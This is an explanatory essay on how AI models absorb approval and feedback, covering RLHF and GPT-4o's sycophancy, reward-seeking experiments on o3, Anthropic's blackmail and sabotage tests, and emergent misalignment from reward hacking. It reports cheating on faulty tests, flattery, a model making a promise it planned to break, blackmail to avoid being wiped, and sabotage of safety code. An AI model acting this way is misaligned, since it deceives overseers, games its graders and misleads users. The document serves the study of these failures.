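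Disapproval clearly reduced copying but did not stop it. Most agents copied the same cheat even when its label said "rejected". In one experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when a note stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheat. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw these cheats still cheated, a far higher rate than among agents working alone.

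A warning from an honest teammate worked better, at least when nobody had approved the cheat. In a team without labels, a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule cut the number of cheaters from 54 out of 84 to 18. The message carried no penalty, so this result fits the idea that a sanction works as information. But when the cheat already had an "accepted" label, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

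Most of the effect of seeing an accepted cheat disappeared when the conversation ended. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The model's weights never changed, so the cheating hadn't become part of the model.

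### Why cheats spread and good manners didn't

GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both studies, so the difference between their results can't come only from using different models. In the café it ignored 173 moves that contradicted its theory, but in the programming task it cheated more after seeing a teammate cheat.

A more likely explanation is that the cheat was useful. In the café, an agent could find its seat and the door without help, so a neighbour's polite walk to the left-hand door solved no problem the agent had noticed. The programmers were stuck because no honest code could pass the test, and a teammate's cheat showed them code that did. Vaid suggests the programmers may have learned a method from the record, which would explain why even rejected cheats spread.

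The incentives were also opposite. The café's newcomer lost 20 points for breaking the rule and could reach both goals without breaking it, while the programmers could gain acceptance only by cheating. In one experiment, agents working alone read a sentence explaining that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, but saw no examples of cheating. Thirty of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without the sentence. Vaid interprets acceptance as a kind of permission, but the sentence also told the agents what would count as success, and these results can't separate the two explanations.

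The programmers also had much less to work out. Their instructions stated the rule, and a single plain-text example was enough to show them how to break it. The café's newcomer had to infer an unknown rule from many small movements and from the absence of red crosses. A model that would follow its neighbours may still fail to detect what they are doing.

Honest teammates also influenced the programming agents. After seeing six honest attempts fail, 14% of the agents cheated, although none of those attempts showed them how. No agent with an empty record cheated. The agents apparently learned from the failed attempts that honesty didn't work.

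Researchers could test this explanation by making good behaviour more useful. They could hide the café's exits, so that a newcomer had to follow somebody who knew the rule to get out. If models copy behaviour because it is useful, they should then learn the café's good manners as readily as the programmers learned to cheat. If they still learn only from their own red crosses, the difficulty lies in working out a rule from other agents' behaviour, and giving them a reason to watch won't be enough.

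## Language models trained on human approval

The language models in the café and on the programming teams had fixed weights, so whatever they picked up from their neighbours lasted only as long as their notes and conversations. Much of how such models treat people comes from earlier training, in which developers reward a model for answers that people prefer. The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

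### From comparisons to a reward

Developers begin with a model that has learned to continue text and has then practised on examples of good answers. RLHF adds these steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request.
2. A person, known as a rater, chooses the better one.
3. Developers use many such choices to train a second network, the *reward model*, which gives any answer a score.
4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

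Raters compare answers because most people find that easier than scoring each one consistently. The reward model then replaces the raters and can score far more answers than they could read.

If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose a woman asks for an opinion on her plan to open a bookshop. Answer A calls the plan inspired, and answer B points out that the rent is higher than the sales she expects. If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, it predicts that 73% of raters will prefer A. With equal scores, it would predict 50%.

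Now a rater chooses B. In the simplest version, training lowers A's score and raises B's by the learning rate times 0.73, the probability the model had given to A. With a learning rate of 0.5, A's score becomes about 1.63 and B's about 1.37, and the predicted preference for A drops to 57%. Only the difference between the scores matters, as with the rewards inferred from people sharing onions.

The last step can turn a slight preference among raters into something the model does every time. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the praise. The reward model then scores the praise about 0.41 higher than the warning, and a language model that simply maximizes this score will praise every bookshop, even though 40% of raters preferred the warning. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. If the model used to give each kind of answer half the time,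 the odds of praise to warning that maximize the score minus the penalty are e^(0.41/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. The model then praises 60% of the time when β is 1, which matches the raters, and about 98% of the time when β is 0.1.

### A caregiver the model never meets

The reward model serves much the same function as Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's internal social reward model, and a learner can exploit its mistakes in the same way. In most other respects, raters differ from typical caregivers.

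A reward model blends the choices of many strangers, unlike a father, who knows his daughter and has more or less one set of standards. The chat-room program Cobot kept a separate policy for each of its users, but developers usually train one language model for everybody. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in spring 2025, and acknowledges that a single default personality can't suit them all.

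Grusec and Goodnow thought that children accept a parent's message partly because they want to please or resemble the parent. A language model has no such relationship with its raters, and training changes its weights whether or not it "accepts" anything. The training data also leaves out the raters' reasons. One rater may have chosen the warning about rent because it was honest and another because it was shorter, but both choices are recorded the same way.

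Finally, the reward model is normally used only during training. When people use the language model, its weights are fixed, so it keeps its trained behavior without further approval, as a learner with a frozen policy does. Disapproval doesn't change the weights either, at least until developers collect it and train a new version.

### ChatGPT becomes a flatterer

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, much more *sycophantic*, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear at the expense of what was true or good for them. The model flattered people. More seriously, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions.

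OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday staff could see something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once. These measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this signal, combined with other changes, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

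A small change in weights can do this suddenly. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main signal and 2 points higher on thumbs. If the main signal has a weight of 1 and thumbs a weight of 0.4, the flattering answer scores 0.2 lower overall. If the weight on thumbs rises to 0.6, it scores 0.2 higher, and training favours it. OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights, but if training works this way, a model can look frank for years while its frankness depends on a narrow balance between the two signals.

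How much the thumbs ratings contributed is uncertain. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither of its accounts includes a comparison with a version trained without the ratings.

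### What the tests missed

OpenAI's standard tests of the new model looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. But the trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These are very close to the approval the model had just been trained to win, so the trial could hardly show whether the model had become too good at pleasing people.

Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, as some testers were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI released the update because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

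In its first account, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Knox and Stone's short-sighted agents could rely on immediate feedback because their trainers had already considered the consequences. But someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job often asks because they can't foresee the consequences, and they may press thumbs-up months before they find out.

OpenAI promised to include tests for sycophancy in its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials go well. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions, to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even subtle changes. In training, it planned to steer models more explicitly away from sycophancy and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

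That last change should help with advice people come to regret, but it won't help much if they never discover the advice was bad. OpenAI also promised users more control over ChatGPT's personality. This would suit people who want blunter answers, but someone who enjoys flattery could presumably use it to get more.

### "Huh?" and "okay"

OpenAI noted that a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, while user feedback as a whole can favour agreeable answers. Liu and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained small language models on parents' responses. Their study concerned grammar rather than values, but with grammar, researchers can check whether the learner improved.

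Parents rarely correct a child's grammar directly, so children must rely on indirect signs, such as requests for clarification like "huh?" or "what?". Liu and colleagues trained a reward model to penalize sentences likely to get this response. Training language models with it raised the estimated chance that a sentence was grammatical by 5.0 percentage points in models first trained on a million words and by 3.1 points in models first trained on ten million. A reward for sentences likely to get an "okay" or "yeah" had no significant effect, presumably because parents say "okay" to all sorts of sentences but are more likely to say "huh?" when something is wrong with one.

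Rewarding sentences that tended to keep the parent on the child's topic lowered the estimated chance the most, by 9.2 and 6.1 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because parents often respond to a child's mistake by restating what the child meant correctly. For example, a child says "he goed home" and her father answers "yes, he went home". His reply stays on topic, so a reward model based on staying on topic can end up rewarding the error.

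The training method itself could improve the models' grammar. When Liu and colleagues used an idealized reward that directly penalized grammatical errors, the models improved both in the sentences they produced and on standard tests, where none of the parents' responses had reliably helped. The reward for staying on topic did increase the share of content words in the models' output. What a learner gets from approval therefore depends on what tends to cause that approval, which may be something the caregiver never meant to teach.

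### Pleasing the grader or sharing its aims

Even when approval rewards the right behaviour, a learner can behave that way for different reasons. A girl may share her toys because she likes her friend's pleasure or because she likes her father's praise. While he praises sharing, nobody can tell which. But if she came to believe that he now preferred her to keep her toys, whether she still shared them would help show her reason.

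Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this idea to test versions of OpenAI's model o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. The researchers work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception and similar problems. They define *reward-seeking* as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Approval in these experiments comes from an automated grader, not a person. The grader scores code, often by running tests.

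The researchers first chose harmless matters of style, such as two ways of building a list in the programming language Python. One is a compact single line, known as a comprehension, and the other is a longer loop. Then they did the following:

1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers, in which the grader rewards compact lines and users prefer loops.
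2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies programming tasks and counted how often each wrote compact lines.
4. They subtracted the second copy's rate from the first's.

If the first copy writes compact lines 80% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is +60 points and the model follows the grader's preferences. A model that follows users' preferences would have a negative gap. A model that writes compact lines equally often, whatever the grader and users prefer, would have a gap of zero.

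The researchers could have just told the model what its grader wanted, but models often recognize such a statement as a test. In one transcript, a model chose the users' preference because it reasoned that graders would reward that. The researchers included a second party because a model that learned only about the grader could infer that users wanted the same thing, and switch styles for their sake. Their longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes a similar inference by a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading only that a fictional EU law required compact lines, the model concluded that the leadership must support the law and started writing compact lines.

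### Promises to a supervisor

Højmark and colleagues tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points during capabilities training, before any safety training. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law, using three matters of style and 14 sets of programming tasks. On average, later versions favored the grader more strongly, while the gaps between the other parties changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python problems but small and mixed on two other sets of tasks, one of them a collection of realistic programming exercises.

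The next experiment replaced style with honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain file-editing tool, and then found that it couldn't finish its work without it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
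|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In one transcript, the late version recalled that the leadership considers any broken commitment a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs tests, which would fail if it kept its word, so it made the promise and planned to break it. The researchers picked this transcript for its clarity, but the difference in rates doesn't depend on what the model wrote in its reasoning. In a second task, which involved falsifying reports to regulators, the late version also responded much more than the early one to its beliefs about the grader.

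The late version broke its promise about as often before it had seen any of the documents, so the 87% doesn't mean that learning the grader rewards finishing made it less honest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did make it far more honest. The early version broke fewer promises after either set of documents, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty had simply made honesty more salient.

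Still, a model that valued keeping promises for its own sake would be unlikely to show a gap of 78 points. This model's honesty looks more like the girl's sharing when she shares only as long as she expects her father to hear about it at dinner. If so, good behaviour in a test is poor evidence of how the model would behave if it believed the grader wanted something else.

The experiment can't show that the model seeks approval for its own sake. The model might seek high scores as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights, and Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't separate the two. The difference would matter most without a grader, when a model that cared only about scores would have nothing to aim for but one that used them as a means would be free to pursue its other goal. The researchers expect reward-seekers to behave unreliably without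 a grader, but they didn't test this, since they changed only what the models believed about the grader's wishes. A further experiment could use documents to teach a model that nobody grades it after release, which would be closer to the father leaving the room.

### How far to trust the measurement

To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the measurement correctly identified whom each copy was trying to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues think its training was too weak to overcome the original model's tendency to favour the grader. A positive gap is therefore weaker evidence than a gap that grows during training, as it did in o3.

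The average gap in favour of the grader was also larger in models trained to reward hack. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had separately trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests. That version had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. The increase was smaller for a reward-hacking version of Kimi K2.5, from 2 points to 15.

Later versions of o3 might simply have been better at absorbing and recalling the documents. The flat results for the other parties are only weak evidence against this explanation, because a model that didn't care whether it pleased users or the leadership would show no gap between them however well it remembered their wishes. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and found none that accounted for the results.

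*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a blog post by vigji, describes a course project that tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The project found no rise in reward-seeking. This doesn't overturn the result for o3, which was trained differently, but it counts against assuming that reinforcement learning always has this effect.

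Newer models seem at least to keep track of graders. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where the instructions didn't mention grading and the model didn't write about it. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward in training fell, so the model was using that representation. But it could still have valued doing the task well, and only a conflict between that and pleasing the grader would show which it valued more.

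### Varied training and general strategies

More varied experience could make reward-seeking worse, although it usually helps correct a learner that has picked up the wrong lesson. An observer who sees people cook in several kitchens can rule out more explanations for their behaviour, and a robot that practises on many routes is less likely to depend on any one of them.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL* proposes that variety is one reason reward-seeking can emerge, and supports this with a toy mathematical model.

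Suppose a language model trains on 1,000 tasks. If they are all of one kind, it can practice a trick that works only on that kind up to 1,000 times. It can also practice reward-seeking, the general strategy of working out what the grader checks, up to 1,000 times. If there are instead 100 kinds with ten tasks each, it can practice each trick at most ten times, but it can still practice reward-seeking up to 1,000 times. In the toy model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety it needs to win, but with enough variety it can win even if it starts out very rare.

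This works only if skill at pleasing one grader carries over to the next. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly argues that training may reinforce widely applicable patterns of thought in more situations. But trying to do what the developers intended also works across most tasks, so variety should favour that as well as reward-seeking.

Graders' mistakes could then determine which kind of model training favours. Suppose 95 out of 100 tasks have a sound grader, and the other five have a faulty test like the one that expected 2 + 2 to equal 5. A model that does what its developers intended earns 95 points, while an equally skilled reward-seeker that spots the faults earns 100, so training favours the reward-seeker. Repairing the five tests would remove this advantage, but both kinds of model would then earn 100, so a model that had already learned to seek reward would not score higher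 by stopping.

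## Language models taught the reasons behind approved behaviour

People who correct children often give reasons, which a grader's score does not include. A father who stops his daughter grabbing a toy can add that grabbing upsets her friend. This explanation is social feedback, even though it gives her no reward. Two sets of experiments at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether the explanation a model gets for its behaviour changes what it does in other situations.

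### Turning down a chance to blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model with the goal of serving American interests handles a company's email. It reads that an employee is about to wipe it from the company's systems and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the wipe.

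In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 not to misbehave. It misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three tests, which gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. In most of the experiments, the model received no reward and learned by imitating written examples, which is closer to a child copying an adult than to a child working for praise.

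The researchers started with about 10,000 examples of an AI in similar dilemmas, keeping only those in which it behaved well. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%. In one example, an AI that assesses damaged fishing boats writes at length about how a rival system threatens its goals, then says it won't commit sabotage.

They then generated new examples with an extra instruction, such as to act openly and leave final decisions to humans, and deleted the instruction before training. The AI still behaved well in every example, but it explained its reasons more fully. When it had a chance to alter performance data, it noted that this would mean falsifying records and chose to object to the unfair measure through proper channels. Training on these examples cut misbehaviour to about 3%.

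In another set of examples, the dilemma belonged to a user who wanted advice. A security architect at a power company, for instance, asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. The AI replies that the decision needs the company's engineers, its leaders and perhaps regulators. It also asks what went wrong in 2019, when an automatic response cut off 47,000 customers. A small amount of this advice worked as well as a far larger set of dilemmas like those in the tests (a token is a word or part of a word):

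| What the model trained on | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

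Anthropic also runs automated audits that cover a much wider range of situations. Training on dilemmas similar to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in these audits, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas.

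A model trained on examples that resemble a test can pass it by recognizing the set-up. If every example with a threatened shutdown and a tempting secret ends in restraint, the model can learn to be careful when those two things appear together, without learning how to respond when a user wants to falsify an expense claim. The advice examples don't put the AI itself under threat, so a model that does better on the tests after training on them has probably learned something more general.

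Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original failure to gaps in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model had no tools. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model relied on what it had learned from general text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. As evidence, they cite a test in which Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

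They also conclude that the reasons in training examples matter more than the actions. The fall from 15% to 3% fits that conclusion, but reasons are not enough on their own. The 85-million-token set was full of ethical reasoning and still did not help in the audits, so the variety of situations seems to matter too. The advice examples depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%, even though an instruction had already encouraged principled answers.

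Rewriting could have improved the reasons, the advice or just the prose. A better test of the reasons would keep every recommendation and replace the reasons with irrelevant ones of the same length.

### Describing a character in documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also tried teaching models the constitution directly. They had Claude write blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about it, along with stories in which an AI behaves well. Some showed an AI setting boundaries or handling self-criticism calmly, and narrated its thoughts. The researchers trained models on this material before teaching them to chat.

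Training on a large collection of documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The 19% isn't comparable with the 22% for Sonnet 4, because these models had only a little ordinary chat training and the figure covers blackmail alone. Training on 14 million tokens of stories alone also reduced misbehaviour. In another experiment, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the stories' psychological detail matters or whether any stories about a kind AI would be enough.

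A model might learn to recite the constitution without following it. Models that recalled it better also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had partly internalized it. But the models answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently, and even Claude Opus 4.5 still did so.

Grusec and Goodnow distinguished understanding a parent's message from accepting it, so a child may be able to state a family rule without regarding it as her own. Comparing a language model to such a child, or its training to a parent explaining the rules, is only an analogy, because these experiments give no evidence that a model takes in an explanation as a child does. Kutasov and colleagues don't compare the model to such a child, though they do draw on human psychology, on the grounds that a model's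 idea of a character comes largely from writing about people. They also liken some of their documents to a student's report on a country's constitution.

The researchers later used reinforcement learning to reward harmless behaviour in versions of a smaller Claude model, some trained on the documents and some not. The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage throughout. In another reinforcement learning experiment, the researchers added tools and more varied instructions to simple chats in which users made harmful requests. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests improved slightly faster than without these additions.

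In both cases the rewards favoured the behaviour the researchers wanted. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would make a model less likely to learn to cheat when training rewards it.

### When training rewards cheating

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, studied that situation in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheats worked. One cheat ends the program and reports success before any test runs. The reward came from software that checked the tests, so it was environmental reward rather than anyone's approval.

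Models that learned to cheat also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to passing tests. They cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their developers' aims. When the researchers asked one to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the project 12% of the time. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds. Ordinary RLHF on chats made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it could act.

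MacDiarmid and colleagues then used a technique called *inoculation prompting*, adding a line to the training instructions that told the models cheating was acceptable in this setting. The models still cheated more than 99% of the time, but their wider misbehaviour, tested later without that line, fell by 75–90%.

Their explanation is that a model has already learned from human writing that cheating goes with other kinds of bad behaviour. Rewarding the model for cheating therefore strengthens those other behaviours too, unless the instructions give the cheating a different meaning. A girl who bluffs at cards has no reason to think she is a liar, but she might think so if her father rewarded her for telling the same lies at dinner.

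Kutasov and colleagues used the same idea in reverse. They put an instruction to stop at nothing before examples of the AI behaving very well, and report that this reduced misbehaviour more. The instruction can't explain the good behaviour, so the model may attribute it to the AI's own character, much as Chernyak's preschoolers may have attributed their sharing to theirs.

### The same message at a different time

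In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the cheating experiment on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, using 103 programming problems with faulty tests. They scored its later misbehaviour on ten measures. One tested whether the model would blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system, and another whether it would frame a colleague so that its company would give the AI more trading to do. Models that learned to cheat without the reassuring line in their instructions misbehaved more than models that had never learned to cheat, while those that learned with the line scored about the same as the models that never had.

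Jose and Stastny then tried teaching the model beforehand that cheating was acceptable, by training it on about 56,000 documents describing how reward hacking helps developers find and fix weaknesses in their tests. The model seemed to accept this. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debates and approved of its own cheating more than the original model did.

When training then rewarded cheating and omitted the reassuring line, this model became even more misaligned than one that had never seen the documents. Its average misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. The documents had made the model more willing to disrupt the monitoring system before any reinforcement learning, but the difference in scores remained when Jose and Stastny excluded that test.

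They suggest that the documents could not override the strong link between cheating and bad behaviour that the model had learned in its original training, and may have strengthened it. Their next experiment supports this. They wrote documents about a link that the model didn't already make, describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After a model trained on these documents learned to cheat, it justified its moral choices by their consequences significantly more often. Neither the cheating nor the documents alone had much effect on its moral reasoning.

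So the same rewarded behaviour can teach a model different things, depending on what the model has learned that behaviour means. But a model's stated beliefs poorly predict what it will learn from a reward. Jose and Stastny caution that they tested only one model, and that 200 million tokens of documents is small compared with the hundreds of billions or trillions in a model's original training. A larger or more specific set of documents might have worked.

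### Other explanations for the reassuring line

The line might limit where the misbehaviour appears without preventing it. A model that always sees "cheating is fine here" during training could learn to behave badly whenever it sees something similar, yet look harmless in tests that leave the line out. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment behind such triggers. Researchers could check by restoring the line and giving the model a chance to do harm unrelated to cheating. If it behaved well, the reassurance had changed what it learned about cheating and not just when to misbehave.

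The line might also leave the model with less to learn. If the model cheats from the first step because its instructions allow it, training hardly needs to change its weights. Jose and Stastny's results count against the simplest version of this idea, since the model trained on documents also learned to cheat faster than usual and ended up worse. But that model still had to go from rarely cheating to always cheating. A fairer comparison would match the models by how much training had changed them.

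A third possibility is that models learn from the disobedience rather than the cheating itself. A model that cheats when its instructions forbid it is rewarded for ignoring the people in charge, but a model that has permission to cheat is not. If this is right, forbidding cheating should produce the most misbehaviour in other situations, permitting it should produce little, and saying nothing should fall in between.

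Golechha, Black and Bloom ran nearly this experiment at the UK AI Security Institute and reported it in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained a small open model, Olmo 7B, with six versions of the instructions, including one that forbade cheating and one that asked for it. Training with the version that asked for cheating produced the most misbehaviour on average, which fits neither the disobedience explanation nor Anthropic's. But Golechha and colleagues agreed with a reader that misbehaviour was too rare, and the uncertainty too large, to conclude much about the instructions.

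### Do the results hold for other models?

Golechha and colleagues mainly aimed to reproduce the original result with models that anyone can download. They used two sizes of Olmo and two of OpenAI's gpt-oss. All four learned to cheat when their instructions described the cheats, but their wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. One Olmo 7B model framed its colleague 65% of the time but misbehaved in at most 6% of trials on each of the other three tests. In one set-up, gpt-oss-120b misbehaved less after training than before. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* also reports models that cheated without becoming severely misaligned.

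Golechha and colleagues suggest that these models may associate cheating with wickedness less strongly than Claude does, or may have a weaker sense of being one particular character. Either would fit Anthropic's explanation, since a model that doesn't associate ending a program early with wrongdoing has no reason to infer that it is a bad model. Golechha and colleagues also point out that their tasks had only three cheats, which a model could memorize without learning anything about cheating in general. Testing how strongly each model links cheating with other wrongdoing before training it would show whether that link predicts the spread.

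No independent team appears to have repeated Kutasov and colleagues' comparison of training methods on another developer's models. The closest evidence is discouraging and comes from OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which describes training a model on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. Documents about badly behaved AIs made the model behave worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. In more realistic chats and tasks, the kind of document made little difference.

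Opinions of this kind of training differ even within Anthropic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) judges that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that a score of zero on their blackmail tests doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

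There is also evidence that narrower fixes can carry over to new settings. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But each method targeted a failure that researchers could already measure, while Lindsey's criticism concerns character, which has to guide a model in situations nobody has thought to measure.

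Differences in the training that followed the documents may explain why Anthropic's improvements lasted and OpenAI's faded. Kutasov and colleagues' later training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, whereas training in reasoning need not reward it. If so, the documents improved Claude's behaviour and later rewards maintained the improvement. Training the same model on the documents and then only on mathematics and programming, with sound tests, would show how much of the improvement lasts without those rewards.

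## Building an AI with a drive for human approval: proposals and objections

Kutasov and colleagues trained a model that had already learned a great deal from human writing. Children, too, come to their lessons already caring about praise, which would otherwise have no effect on them. For more than twenty years, researchers have argued about what a learner must start with for a good upbringing to work, and whether engineers could build it into an AI.

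Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison made an early proposal. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, rejected fixed laws for robots because laws are ambiguous, and a super-intelligent machine could search them for loopholes like a lawyer. He wanted machines to have an innate love for all humans, which designers would create like this:

1. Simple machines learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
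2. Designers build the finished recognizer into a more powerful machine, which gets a positive reward when people are happy and a negative one when they are unhappy.
3. The powerful machine learns to predict people's future happiness and treats those predictions as rewards too.

Developers later trained chatbots in a similar way, using a network that predicts raters' choices instead of one that recognizes happiness. But Hibbard's machine would keep its recognizer after training and could get reward from anyone's face, so it wouldn't need one particular caregiver to stay.

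Hibbard saw some of the dangers, including that a machine built only to raise average happiness could kill unhappy people. If one person's happiness is 9 out of 10 and another's is 1, the average is 5, and killing the unhappy person would raise it to 9. He suggested a mother's love as the model instead, because a mother values each child and puts her energy where it is needed. He later proposed counting the dead as maximally unhappy. If that means a score of 0, the killing would lower the average to 4.5.

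### Tiny smiling faces

In a book chapter on AI risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used Hibbard's proposal as an example of failure. *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) quotes the chapter's question about what a powerful enough machine of this kind would do: "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?" If the recognizer responded to these pictures as it does to a person's smile, the machine could earn far more reward by making them than by making people happy.

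Hibbard thought this was contradictory because it assumed a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny picture from a human face. In an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard added that anyone who could build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer more accurate than a human.

Yudkowsky replied the next day that a more intelligent machine would not necessarily sort examples the way its designers wanted. Any machine can detect that a molecular picture differs from a face, but it also has to decide whether both count as smiles. *Magical Categories* argues that examples alone can't settle this.

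There are 2⁴ = 16 possible images of four pixels, each black or white, and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to sort those images into smiles and everything else. If trainers label ten of the images, 2⁶ = 64 of these sortings still agree with every label, because the other six images could each go either way. A black-or-white image 256 pixels square has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images. Trainers could never label more than a tiny fraction of them, so how the machine sorts the rest depends on how it generalizes.

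Yudkowsky also points out that a young machine can't make molecular faces, so nobody will have a reason to teach it that they don't count. Once it can make them, their number will outweigh any human frowns.

Hibbard answered that people agree about what is human and what isn't, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to sort things as they do. By then he had replaced the fixed recognizer with two learning processes. One keeps learning to recognize humans and their happiness, with people's agreement as its reward, while the other learns behaviour that increases the happiness the first recognizes. Yudkowsky thought this only shifted the problem to recognizing people's agreement, because the machine could mass-produce things that resembled programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms.

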